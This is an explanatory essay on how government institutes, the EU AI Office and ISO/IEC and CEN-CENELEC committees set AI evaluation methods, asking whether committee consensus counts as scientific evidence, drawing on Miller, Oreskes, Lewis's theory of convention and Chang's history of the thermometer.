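# How governments and standards bodies codify AI evaluation methods, and whether the result is science or convention

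## Who writes the rules for testing AI, and what force they have

AI evaluation means giving an AI model or system tasks to support a claim about it, such as that it can repair faulty software or that it refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. Researchers and companies long chose their own tests. Since 2023, government institutes, the European Commission and international standards committees have begun to set out how testers should work. Most of what they have written is voluntary, and much of it is still in draft.

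A company about to release a language model may have to show that the model gives no real help to someone who wants to break into a computer network. It could ask the model several hundred questions about software flaws and count the right answers. It could give the model a command line and a practice network with known weaknesses, and see how far it gets. Or it could recruit people with little training, give half of them the model, and compare what the two groups achieve. A model may look harmless on one of these tests and dangerous on another, so someone must decide which test counts and how hard the tester has to try before anyone can agree that the company has made its case.

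A benchmark is an evaluation that uses a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. A recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, which the company Scale AI built in partnership with a US government centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested roughly 30 leading models, which were generally right about half the time, and that the best was right about 67% of the time. Scale keeps the questions private because models learn tests that circulate widely. These scores don't measure how much a novice would gain from the answers. To find that out, a researcher would need to compare novices who have the model with novices who don't.

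Elicitation means using prompts, tools, settings or fine-tuning (extra training on selected examples) to bring out what a model can do. A model that fails a hacking exercise at the first attempt may pass it with clearer instructions, a debugging tool or fifty more attempts. In *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) distinguishes tests of best-case performance from tests of performance in expected real-world use, and says the choice depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Best-case performance matters more for a claim about cyberattacks, since a determined attacker will also try hard, but a company testing its own model has an interest in stopping elicitation early.

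### The four groups of authors

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Department of Commerce, has no power to regulate AI companies. Two parts of it work on AI testing. The Information Technology Laboratory handles general measurement research and NIST's work on standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has since changed its name again, makes voluntary agreements with companies for access to models before release, and tests models for national security risks. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

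CAISI also belongs to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which ten governments launched in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's mission statement (2024) described the members as "technical organisations", which was not yet true of all of them. Australia's government announced its own institute only on 25 November 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. The members run tests together and publish advice. Their first joint exercise, on Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B, covered academic knowledge, hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) and performance in several languages. NIST's *FACT SHEET* on the launch lists, among the lessons, that small differences in method can affect results.

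The European Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. It is the only one of the four groups that can take enforcement action against a developer. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the Commission's powers, and gives 2 August 2026 as the date enforcement could begin. The EU is also a member of the Network, which therefore includes a regulator alongside technical organisations.

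Committees of standards bodies are the last group. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI, SC 42. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have their own committee, which writes standards at the European Commission's request to support the AI Act. National standards bodies vote in both committees, and the drafters come from companies, governments, universities and civil society. In *The International AI Standards Landscape*, NIST describes government agencies in the American system as one set of stakeholders among many. Its staff contribute to SC 42 projects, including a series on AI testing with two parts on red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system misbehave.

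### What the documents are and whom they bind

| Document | Who approves it | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline | The government body that writes it, usually after public comment | Nobody | NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models (draft, 2026) |
| Joint test report | The institutes that ran the test | Nobody | The Network's 2024 exercise on Llama 3.1 405B |
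| Code of practice | Independent experts draft it; the Commission and a board of EU member states judge whether it is adequate | Companies that sign commit themselves to it; others may comply with the AI Act by other means | The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) |
| Technical specification | The national members of an ISO/IEC committee, by ballot | Nobody, unless a law or contract names it | ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022, on measuring how well programs classify |
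| International standard | National standards bodies, by ballot in the committee and then more widely | Nobody, unless a law or contract names it | ISO/IEC 42001:2023, on how an organisation manages its AI |
| Harmonised standard | The national members of CEN or CENELEC, by vote; the Commission then cites it in the EU's Official Journal | Nobody, but a company that follows it gains a presumption of compliance with the law | prEN 18286, on quality management, drafted with a view to citation |

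The third column lists few obligations, but a voluntary text can gain force when other bodies build on it. According to NIST, standards already refer explicitly to its voluntary framework for managing AI risk, and its "Zero Drafts" project writes early texts that standards committees can take over. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) acknowledges that the Network's institutes built their first guidance on NIST AI 800-2. Companies that sign the EU code agree in turn to draw on information from the Network when they identify risks, where the AI Office has endorsed that information for the purpose. Government purchasing can also give voluntary texts force. NIST lists a memorandum between CAISI and the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support evaluation during procurement. A choice that a few NIST staff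 make in a draft could therefore affect a European developer who never read it, though nobody has yet traced such a case from start to finish.

The company with the cyber claim would still find no answer. NIST's guideline and the Network's are optional. The Network's document, NAAIMES (2026) (the initials of its current name), also excludes the interpretation of results, adversarial testing and most tests of AI agents that use tools over many steps. A realistic hacking test is usually a test of such an agent. Under the EU code the company must run evaluations, and it chooses suitable methods from a list that includes benchmarks, red-teaming and studies with human participants. The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*,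 reported that the White House had disclosed neither the document nor the metrics.

In practice, the company mostly decides for itself. CAISI and UK AISI do test models themselves, and CAISI has assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The Federation of American Scientists therefore overstates the case in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) when it says that safety claims for AI still rest entirely on tests that companies run or on assessors they select. However, the government testers need the maker's consent to test an unreleased model.

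### From 2023 to late 2026

- October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI. Among the resulting tasks, NIST lists guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, and guidelines for red-teaming.
- November 2023: The UK sets up its AI Safety Institute, and the US government announces one of its own at NIST.
- May 2024: The Commission founds the AI Office.
- July 2024: The US institute publishes a draft on the risk that people misuse powerful models. A second draft follows in January 2025, as NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) page records.
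- November 2024: Ten governments launch the Network in San Francisco.
- February 2025: The UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- June 2025: The US institute becomes CAISI.
- July and August 2025: The EU code appears, and on 2 August the AI Act's rules for new general-purpose models take effect. Models already on the market have until August 2027.
- December 2025: The Network becomes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.
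- Early 2026: CAISI asks for comments on NIST AI 800-2, and the Network publishes a first list of points on which its members agree.
- July 2026: The Network completes its first guidance for evaluators.
- September 2026: President Trump signs the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" in federal usage. CAISI becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).
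- November 2026: CAISSI opens a draft for comment under the new vocabulary, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the help that a person gets from a model beyond what that person could do alone.

Three bodies dropped the word "safety" from their names within a year, and officials gave different reasons. In Britain, ministers said the institute would concentrate on serious security risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and leave aside bias and free speech. In the United States, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". His statement (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*) still assigned the centre to test for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and FedScoop judged its main role "more or less the same".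 For the Network, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025), in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, cited evolving priorities and the need for the science to keep pace with the technology. The UK took over as the Network's coordinator at the same time.

Trump's 2026 order is the clearest case of a change in wording alone. The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines "super intelligence" as whatever the existing statute calls artificial intelligence, until a later order or Congress changes the definition. The stated reason for the new term is that today's systems far exceed what people had in mind when they coined the older one. According to the newspaper, the aim was to improve public opinion of a technology that many Americans distrust. The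 centre's tasks, as listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also match Lutnick's 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The last claim rests on two anonymous former officials. The draft on uplift came out about two weeks after the report, so the centre was still producing guidance, even if it was no longer publishing test results.

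These bodies also openly pursue aims besides measurement. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), which announced the Network's first points of agreement, described the purpose of CAISI's participation as technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It also promised "gold-standard measurement science". A method that such a body recommends might both serve the national interest and be correct, but the recommendation alone does not show which consideration led to it.

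### A finding or a choice

Some of the recommendations these bodies make to evaluators rest on findings that nobody in the field disputes, while others are choices made for convenience. It follows from ordinary statistics, for example, that a tester who reports a score without estimating its uncertainty may mistake luck for skill. Using one layout for all test reports is a matter of convenience, since it makes the reports easier to compare but several layouts would work equally well.

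The cyber test mixes the two. If the model breaks into the practice network in 2 of 100 attempts, researchers can measure how the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts. They can also study how often real attackers try and how much they spend. But measurement can't determine the success rate at which the company has failed to make its case. Someone has to choose that number, because it depends on how much risk the public should bear. When a committee writes it into a standard next to the statistical advice, the two look alike.

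The Network's early work mixes science and convention. The points of consensus that UK AISI reported include uncertainty estimates, which statistical theory supports, and headline findings that a non-specialist can follow, which reflect a decision about whom the reports should serve. The open questions are mixed too. Members had not agreed how flexible a template for reports should be, which they could settle by a vote. They also had not worked out how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and surroundings, as opposed to the model inside it. Voting on that question would give them a rule but would not add to their knowledge of systems. NIST also acknowledges, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices to support valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

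## Consensus in a standards body and consensus in a science

Standards committees and scientists mean different things by "consensus". Under ISO's definition, as NIST explains, a document must be "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" to be a standard. A scientist who reports a consensus on the cause of stomach ulcers means that the researchers who studied the evidence reached the same answer. A reader of a standard on AI testing could easily take the word in the scientist's sense.

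### What ISO and IEC mean by the word

In the rules for their technical work, ISO/IEC (2026) define consensus as "general agreement", characterized by "the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from "any important part of the concerned interests". It also involves a process of "seeking to take into account the views of all parties concerned" and trying "to reconcile any conflicting arguments". They add that consensus "need not imply unanimity".

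Opposition is "sustained" when an important part of the interests concerned voices it in a minuted meeting and maintains it, and it is incompatible with what the rest of the committee has agreed. The committee's leaders decide, case by case, which interests are concerned and whether the objectors are an important part of them. If they decide the objectors are not, they record the objection and carry on. Otherwise they must try in good faith to resolve it, but the committee can proceed if they fail. The objectors can then appeal.

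Suppose a small university laboratory objects that a draft test of reasoning really measures what a model has memorised. The chair may conclude that one laboratory is not an important part of the interests concerned. The draft then goes forward by consensus, even if the laboratory is right.

The definition of consensus mentions arguments but not evidence. A committee therefore can't simply ignore a technical objection, but reconciling two arguments is different from finding out which is correct. ISO/IEC say they require consensus because it produces standards that will be "accepted and widely used", and they don't claim that it settles who is right.

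### From proposal to publication

In SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI, each country's national standards body has one vote. National bodies join either as participating members, which have a duty to vote, or as observers, which may comment and attend meetings. The experts who write the drafts sit in working groups in a personal capacity and do not vote there on behalf of a country. The chair has no vote either.

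An international standard normally passes through these stages:

1. **Proposal.** A national body, a committee or another authorised organisation proposes a project. Participating members usually have 12 weeks to vote. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least five must offer experts (four in a committee with 16 or fewer participating members).
2. **Working draft.** A working group writes a text and continues until its members reach consensus.
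3. **Committee draft.** National bodies comment for eight to 16 weeks, and the committee must respond to every comment. The chair judges whether there is consensus. In case of doubt, a two-thirds vote of the participating members can be enough to move on.
4. **Enquiry.** All national bodies, including those outside the committee, have 12 weeks to vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
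5. **Final draft.** If the committee wants to make technical changes after the enquiry, it normally holds another vote, which lasts six weeks and has the same thresholds. A draft that needs no technical changes can go straight to publication.

A technical specification, the lower-ranking document for subjects still under development, can skip the committee draft and enquiry stages. Participating members have eight weeks to vote on it, and it passes if two-thirds of those voting approve. The rule that no more than a quarter of the votes can be against does not apply.

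If 30 participating members vote 20 to 10 in favour, a technical specification passes. An international standard fails on the same vote because a third of the votes are against it, unless ten national bodies from outside the committee also vote in favour and bring that share down to a quarter. If a draft fails as an international standard, the committee may still publish it as a technical specification with a two-thirds majority. ISO and IEC also permit competing specifications with different technical solutions.

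Abstentions do not count in any of these votes. In ballots on finished drafts, a vote against also does not count unless a technical comment accompanies it. A vote in favour needs no explanation, so a country can help approve a test method that nobody there has tried, although ISO and IEC encourage national bodies to abstain when they lack expert input.

Four organisations representing consumers, workers, environmental interests and small firms receive EU money to take part in JTC 21, CEN and CENELEC's AI committee, but only the national delegations can vote. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), any stakeholder in a member country may comment on a draft during the public enquiry, whether or not they belong to the national body.

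### Who sits on the committees

CEN and CENELEC do not publish lists of participants, and their code of conduct forbids members to reveal who else attends. The most detailed count is in *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group found 143 people by searching LinkedIn for those who claimed to work on JTC 21 and adding some whom others had named. Of these, 54 represented corporations and 24 represented consultancies (together 55%), 23 came from universities and think tanks (16%), and 13 came from civil society (9%). Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives worked for American companies, and Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each.

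Some national committees do publish their membership, and its makeup is similar. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, industry holds more than half the places on the French committee, while academics and researchers hold 18% and civil society holds 4%. Two of the British committee's 89 members come from civil society, and 30 of the Dutch committee's 52 come from industry. The Observatory found no recent figures for ISO/IEC as a whole.

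The LinkedIn method could overstate the share of business, because consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their committee work, while a civil servant may have none. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to assume such a bias, but it couldn't check, and it missed many people. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200 but doesn't dispute the main finding. It acknowledges that industry supplies the majority and calls this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It adds that consumer groups, unions and experts in fundamental rights take part in far greater numbers than in other work on product safety.

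The secretariat of JTC 21 did not answer the group's request for a list of participants. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, conceded in an interview that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profit groups, "even when the latter mobilise everything they can". According to the Commission, CEN and CENELEC had set up a task force to produce official statistics.

After a complaint from the same campaigners, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025 into whether the European Commission makes the process open and inclusive enough. In its reply, the Commission accepted that it had to monitor the work closely, and described standardisation itself as private, "market driven and consensus-based". Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers without votes. The Commission knew how many experts were involved, but it had told the campaigners that it held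 no documents showing their affiliations.

The number of seats a group holds is only a rough guide to its influence. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. If that is typical, who writes the standards matters more than the make-up of the whole committee.

### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

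In *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller notes that researchers can agree for bad reasons, such as a shared prejudice or a wish to stand together against a common opponent. He argues that agreement points to knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it, and he gives three conditions under which this is likely. The researchers must mean the same things by their terms and share standards of evidence, since otherwise they may only seem to agree. Their evidence must appear to come from several lines of work that support the same conclusion. And the group must be socially diverse, so that a common interest or bias can't easily explain their agreement.

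Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, argues in *Why Trust Science?* (2019) that scientific claims deserve trust when they have survived vetting and criticism by a diverse community of experts. In her best-known study of a consensus, a 2004 essay, she examined the abstracts of 928 papers on climate change and found none that rejected the view that human activity was causing recent warming. She inferred the consensus from what the researchers had published separately, not from an agreement they had been asked to reach.

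By these accounts, a standards committee does poorly on shared standards of evidence, because its members include engineers, lawyers and trade unionists, who would not judge a study in the same way. A clause may or may not rest on varied evidence. ISO/IEC allow for gathering such evidence by not counting the time a committee spends on trials in several laboratories towards its deadline, but they do not make such trials a general condition of approval.

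Diversity is harder to judge, because a company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. A committee with delegates from thirty countries may therefore be less varied than it looks. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory of people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions at a meeting and turned out to "have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumers' organisation BEUC, also recalled experts from one company defending each other's comments while representing different countries. Agreement among such colleagues should count as roughly one opinion.

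### The case against treating a committee's agreement as evidence

The sceptical argument runs as follows:

1. Agreement on a claim is evidence for it only if people would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false.
2. A standards committee reaches agreement when no important interest keeps up its opposition and enough national bodies vote in favour.
3. Members support or oppose a text partly because of its cost, its effect on competitors, and how well it fits what they already do.
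4. These reasons can lead them to accept a false claim as readily as a true one, and the rules don't oblige anyone to test the claim before the vote.
5. Therefore the committee's agreement is not, by itself, evidence that the claim is true.

If a committee would approve 90% of sound test methods and 80% of unsound ones, its approval multiplies the odds that a method is sound by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, which makes it weak evidence. If the committee would still approve 90% of sound methods but only 10% of unsound ones, its approval multiplies the odds by nine. Nobody has measured these rates for any committee that writes AI standards.

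The weakest step in the argument is therefore the inference from members' mixed motives to the claim that they would accept falsehoods as readily as truths. A committee with several good statisticians would probably notice a wrong formula, and none of them would gain much by letting it through, so the committee's agreement on the formula would be some evidence that it is right. That evidence would come from the statisticians' checking, however, and a reader could learn more by asking what they had checked. The sceptic's conclusion holds best for a clause that decides how much testing a company must pay for, because competent people have reasons to disagree about it that have nothing to do with what the tests measure. "No evidence" is too strong as a general verdict, but a committee's agreement adds little until the reader knows who examined the claim and what those people stood to lose.

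#### A committee adopts a sound method

A committee might require testers to report a 95% confidence interval for the model that broke into a practice network in 2 of 100 attempts. The interval comes from a method that would capture the true success rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The simplest textbook formula gives −0.7% to 4.7%, although a success rate can't be negative. A formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927 gives about 0.6% to 7.0%. If the attempts are independent, anyone can calculate how often each formula captures the true rate, and Wilson's generally comes closer to 95% when successes are rare.

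If the committee adopts Wilson's formula for confidence intervals, its standard is right because the formula works, which doesn't depend on the vote. But other sound formulas exist, and the 95% confidence level is a convention, so by fixing both the committee makes results from different laboratories easier to compare.

#### A committee drops a sound requirement

Suppose the draft also says that testers "shall" give the model fifty attempts and a debugging tool, because experiments have shown that a single attempt without tools badly understates what models can do. A large company objects to the cost. Its staff sit on several national committees, and the chair begins to doubt that the draft will pass the ballot. The working group changes "shall" to "should", the company drops its objection, and the committee reaches consensus.

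Under the rules, the chair could have recorded the objection and continued. But the later ballots concern the whole draft, so any group that can gather more than a quarter of the votes can threaten to block it over one clause. ISO/IEC also cancel projects that take too long, normally after 36 months, which gives the other members a reason to settle.

Some testimony suggests that this happens. An anonymous expert who works in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that "requirements cost industry a lot of money", and that lobbying was why ISO/IEC standards often contained only recommendations. Hallensleben, speaking on the record, said more mildly that many stakeholders "prefer standards that focus on best practice rather than enforceable requirements". Neither account describes how a specific clause on AI testing was drafted and then deleted.

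The experiments in the example are as good after the change as before it. A reader who took the published standard for a summary of the science would wrongly conclude that researchers doubted the need for repeated attempts. What a standard leaves out is therefore a worse guide to the evidence than what it includes, because a missing clause may have been dropped only for being expensive, while an included one was at least kept over the objections of people who wanted it gone.

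### What the parties know

The best defence of stakeholder consensus is that people other than researchers have relevant knowledge. A hospital knows how staff use a diagnostic system at the end of a night shift. A testing laboratory knows which instructions its technicians misread, and a trade union may hear about uses of an AI system that its developer never planned. A test method can be valid but impractical because it takes six months or depends on data that companies can't legally share. Agreement among the people who would have to run a test is good evidence that they can run it.

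New parties can also expose a mistake that a narrower group had stopped noticing. ISO's AI standards treated risk as a matter for the organisation, so a firm could weigh possible harm against profit. According to the expert active in both committees, nobody challenged this in SC 42 until JTC 21 had to write standards to support a law on health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission agrees that ISO's notion of risk does not match the AI Act's. The older definition served a different purpose rather than being false, but it took people with other aims to notice this.

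This defence depends on the affected parties taking part, and the membership counts suggest that many do not. It also applies to only some kinds of claim. A company is well placed to say what a test would cost, though it has an interest in saying the cost is high. But its consent is not evidence of whether the test measures the ability to carry out a cyberattack.

According to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, a group of academics wants the Commission to issue its own specifications through a more open and participatory process, alongside the work of the standards bodies. Wider participation would help include the missing parties and give the public a better claim to have been heard, but it would not settle whether the chosen tests are valid.

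### A proposal to let researchers settle it

Some would rather have scientists form their own consensus for the committees to draw on. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposed that NeurIPS, the large annual machine learning conference, lead this effort. He defines scientific consensus as "general agreement among experts in a scientific field" that rests on rigorous evidence accumulated over time. He argues that many institutions produce evidence about AI, and that the International AI Safety Report summarises it well, but that there is no established process for agreeing on what the evidence means.

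Bommasani gives two examples of missing agreement, one of which is the choice of evaluations. The AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them with protocols that reflect the state of the art, but researchers have not agreed which protocols those are. Bommasani wants them to work out which evaluations are valid and reliable, and what each costs to run. How much cost to impose on companies would remain a political decision. Researchers might also find that no evaluation in some field, such as biosecurity, has expert support, which would itself be useful to know.

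The other example is thresholds, the measurable limits that determine which models or companies a rule covers. President Biden's 2023 executive order set one at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training. Some researchers defend such limits if governments apply them well. Others consider computing power a poor proxy for risk, and a third group would use it only alongside measures closer to the harm. Computing power may predict risk badly, but it is easy to measure, whereas the more informative data on how people use a released model are hard to collect.

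The proposal is modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors work by discussion, not voting. When they can't agree, they report the uncertainty in fixed terms tied to ranges of probability, and they may describe rival interpretations. Governments edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto a change that misstates the science. A standards committee has no such veto. For NeurIPS, Bommasani suggests smaller trials: a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference.

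Bommasani answers two objections. Many researchers would say that a scientific conference should stay out of policy. He replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy and that which tests to trust is a scientific question. Others would say that AI researchers are too divided, since some expect machines to replace all human labour within a few years and others expect an important but normal technology. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely at first, and that people who disagree about the future can still agree on how to measure the present. That seems right for narrow questions, such as whether a benchmark has too many faulty items. It is less convincing for the questions regulators most want answered, because AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, and Bommasani himself reports the criticism that the IPCC's search for agreement favours expected outcomes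 and plays down extreme ones.

A further difficulty is that the AI industry helps to fund NeurIPS, supplies many of its attendees and has a place in its leadership. Bommasani acknowledges this and believes that conflict-of-interest rules, like those the conference uses in reviewing papers, can manage it. But on Miller's account, a shared interest must not explain an agreement, and some of the companies with an interest in NeurIPS also send staff to the standards committees. Members of a working group told to produce a consensus also have a reason to agree besides the evidence. The surveys look like the safest of the trials, because they could record what researchers think without pressing them to agree.

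Researchers also need to see the same evidence before they can base a consensus on it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that the most consequential claims about AI safety are often the hardest to check, because companies withhold the prompts, scoring rules and model versions behind them. When a paper claims that a model is safe enough, they want NeurIPS to require its authors to publish this material, or to show it to confidential reviewers if publication would be dangerous. Authors who can do neither would have to weaken the claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues present such disclosure as one input to the consensus that Bommasani wants. Disclosure may have to come first, because experts who agree about a test they could not inspect are mostly trusting the company that ran it.

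## When a measurement convention is legitimate

Researchers who could inspect every prompt and scoring rule would still have to make some choices that evidence cannot settle, such as the confidence level. Physicists made similar choices when they learned to measure temperature, and this did not make thermometers less useful. Conventions cause trouble when nobody can correct them, or when the people who agreed on them used them to decide something they had no right to decide.

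### Conventions that solve a coordination problem

Most philosophers who write about convention start from David Lewis's account in *Convention* (1969). Lewis studied coordination problems, in which each person does best by fitting in with the others and more than one arrangement would work. Drivers care little whether they keep left or right, as long as everyone else does the same. In Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system cut off local calls after three minutes, residents made a habit of letting the original caller call back. Having the other person call back would have worked almost as well.

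Lewis's full definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives it, has five conditions. A regular way of acting in a recurring situation is a convention if:

1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that all conform, as long as all but one at most already do;
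5. everyone would equally prefer that all conform to some rival regularity, if all but one at most already did.

These facts must also be common knowledge, so that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. The fifth condition makes a convention arbitrary. The rival can be worse, as long as people would follow it if the others did. Legal penalties don't make a rule less conventional, since drivers would change sides of the road if everyone else did, whatever the police wanted. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) argues that even a single tester can have a convention, because people coordinate with their past and future selves. A laboratory does this when it keeps the same prompt layout from year to year.

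If one laboratory reports 90% intervals and another reports 95% intervals, they have a coordination problem, because each may prefer its own level but both gain from a common one. A limit on how often a model may break into a practice network is different, because a company whose model exceeds the limit would rather have no common limit. Similarly, Lewis says that the way guests dress at a party is not a convention if some of them want to dress like the majority but also want a few others to dress badly so that they can sneer at them.

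Lewis defines convention without judging which conventions are fair or wise. In one of his examples, firms keep their prices in step without an explicit agreement, which suits them but not their customers. In another, hunters each catch rabbits, although they could eat well by catching a stag together, because anyone who hunts stag alone goes hungry. AI companies that all ran the same cheap test could be in either position.

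### How researchers got out of the thermometer's circle

Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, describes a harder problem in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Lecture notes on the book, NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, set it out in four steps, which run as follows for a mercury thermometer:

1. A researcher wants to measure temperature.
2. Nobody can read a temperature directly from nature, so the researcher reads the height of a column of mercury and infers the temperature.
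3. The inference needs a law that connects the two, such as that mercury expands by the same amount for every degree.
4. To test the law, the researcher must compare the heights with the true temperatures, which requires a thermometer that already works.

The circularity mattered in practice because different liquids gave different readings. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water can all be set to agree at 0 and 100 degrees, but when the mercury reads 50, the alcohol reads 44 and the water 26. Theory could not show which liquid was right. In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang explains that a trustworthy theory of how liquids expand would itself depend on trustworthy thermometers.

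Jean-André De Luc tried to break the circle in 1772 by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should give a temperature exactly halfway between the two, which was 40 on his 80-degree scale. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol 33.7 and the water 19.2, so he concluded that mercury was nearly right. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each additional degree. John Dalton argued that the mixture's true temperature was higher than De Luc's figure, and René-Just Haüy that it was lower. Settling the disagreement would have required a thermometer already known to be accurate, which is what De Luc was trying to find.

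In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of one type agree with each other, since a real temperature can't have two values at once. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures because the glass also expands. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of one kind of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Air thermometers that Regnault filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out that this showed the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals but did not prove it correct. If two types had both passed the test but disagreed with each other, the test could not have decided between them.

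Chang calls the wider process "epistemic iteration". Researchers adopt a standard they know is uncertain, use it to learn more, and then go back and correct it. People first judged heat by touch, and they trusted early instruments because the liquid rose when things felt warmer. They then used those instruments to find errors in touch. If someone moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into the same lukewarm bucket, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second, but the instrument gives a single reading. Regnault even used mercury thermometers inside his air apparatus, where their errors were too small to matter.

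According to NYU's notes on Chang's later chapters, he judges this progress by qualities such as accuracy, consistency and scope. Nobody could measure it by its distance from the truth. Iteration can fail, and Chang gives alchemy as an example of a starting point that led to a dead end.

Regnault relied on agreement between instruments, not between people as a standards committee does. The makers of the two mercury thermometers could not have removed the 6.5-degree gap by compromise. AI testers face the same circularity when they check a test of hacking ability, because they know that ability mainly through other tests. They can make progress if a benchmark, a practice network and a study with human participants all support the same conclusion, since these methods are likely to go wrong in different ways. *Sensory Measurements* (Chang and Barwich, 2015) extends the same reasoning beyond physics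 to tests of people's sense of smell.

### Units, fixed points and pass marks

A unit is an arbitrary but useful choice. Anyone can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit without losing information. A confidence level is similar if testers publish their raw counts, because a reader who prefers 90% can recalculate the interval. The people who use a unit need to agree on it, but they don't need to justify it further.

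A fixed point is a provisional choice that rests on a claim about the world that may prove false. In 1693 Edmond Halley complained that each thermometer maker used his own standards "without any agreement or reference to one another". According to NYU's notes on the first chapter, people proposed melting snow, the heat of blood, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water in which a person could hold a hand still. The Royal Society appointed a committee in 1776 to recommend fixed points.

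Boiling water was an obvious choice for a fixed point on the thermometer, but its temperature varied. De Luc found that it rose by more than a degree between the first bubbles and a vigorous boil, and that water he had shaken in a flask for four weeks to remove the air did not boil until 112.2°C. Henry Cavendish recommended placing the thermometer in the steam instead, which gave much steadier readings. About a century later, John Aitken found that steam could also cool below its supposed fixed point without condensing if the air contained no dust. The people who adopted the steam point had not known that it worked because ordinary air is dusty.

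One number can involve both an arbitrary choice and an empirical one. The zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary in principle, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* adds that the selection of fixed points "has involved complex empirical considerations". Whether to call the freezing point 0 or 32 is a matter of taste, but it takes experiments to find out whether water always freezes at the same temperature.

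A **pass mark** is a substantive choice because it decides who passes. A thermometer can show that a child's temperature is 37.9°C, but not whether a school should send children home at 37.5°C or 38°C. That depends on how the school weighs a missed lesson against the risk of infecting others. The same issue arises with legal limits on the computing power used to train a model and with the American four-fifths rule, which compares how often a hiring procedure selects people from different groups.

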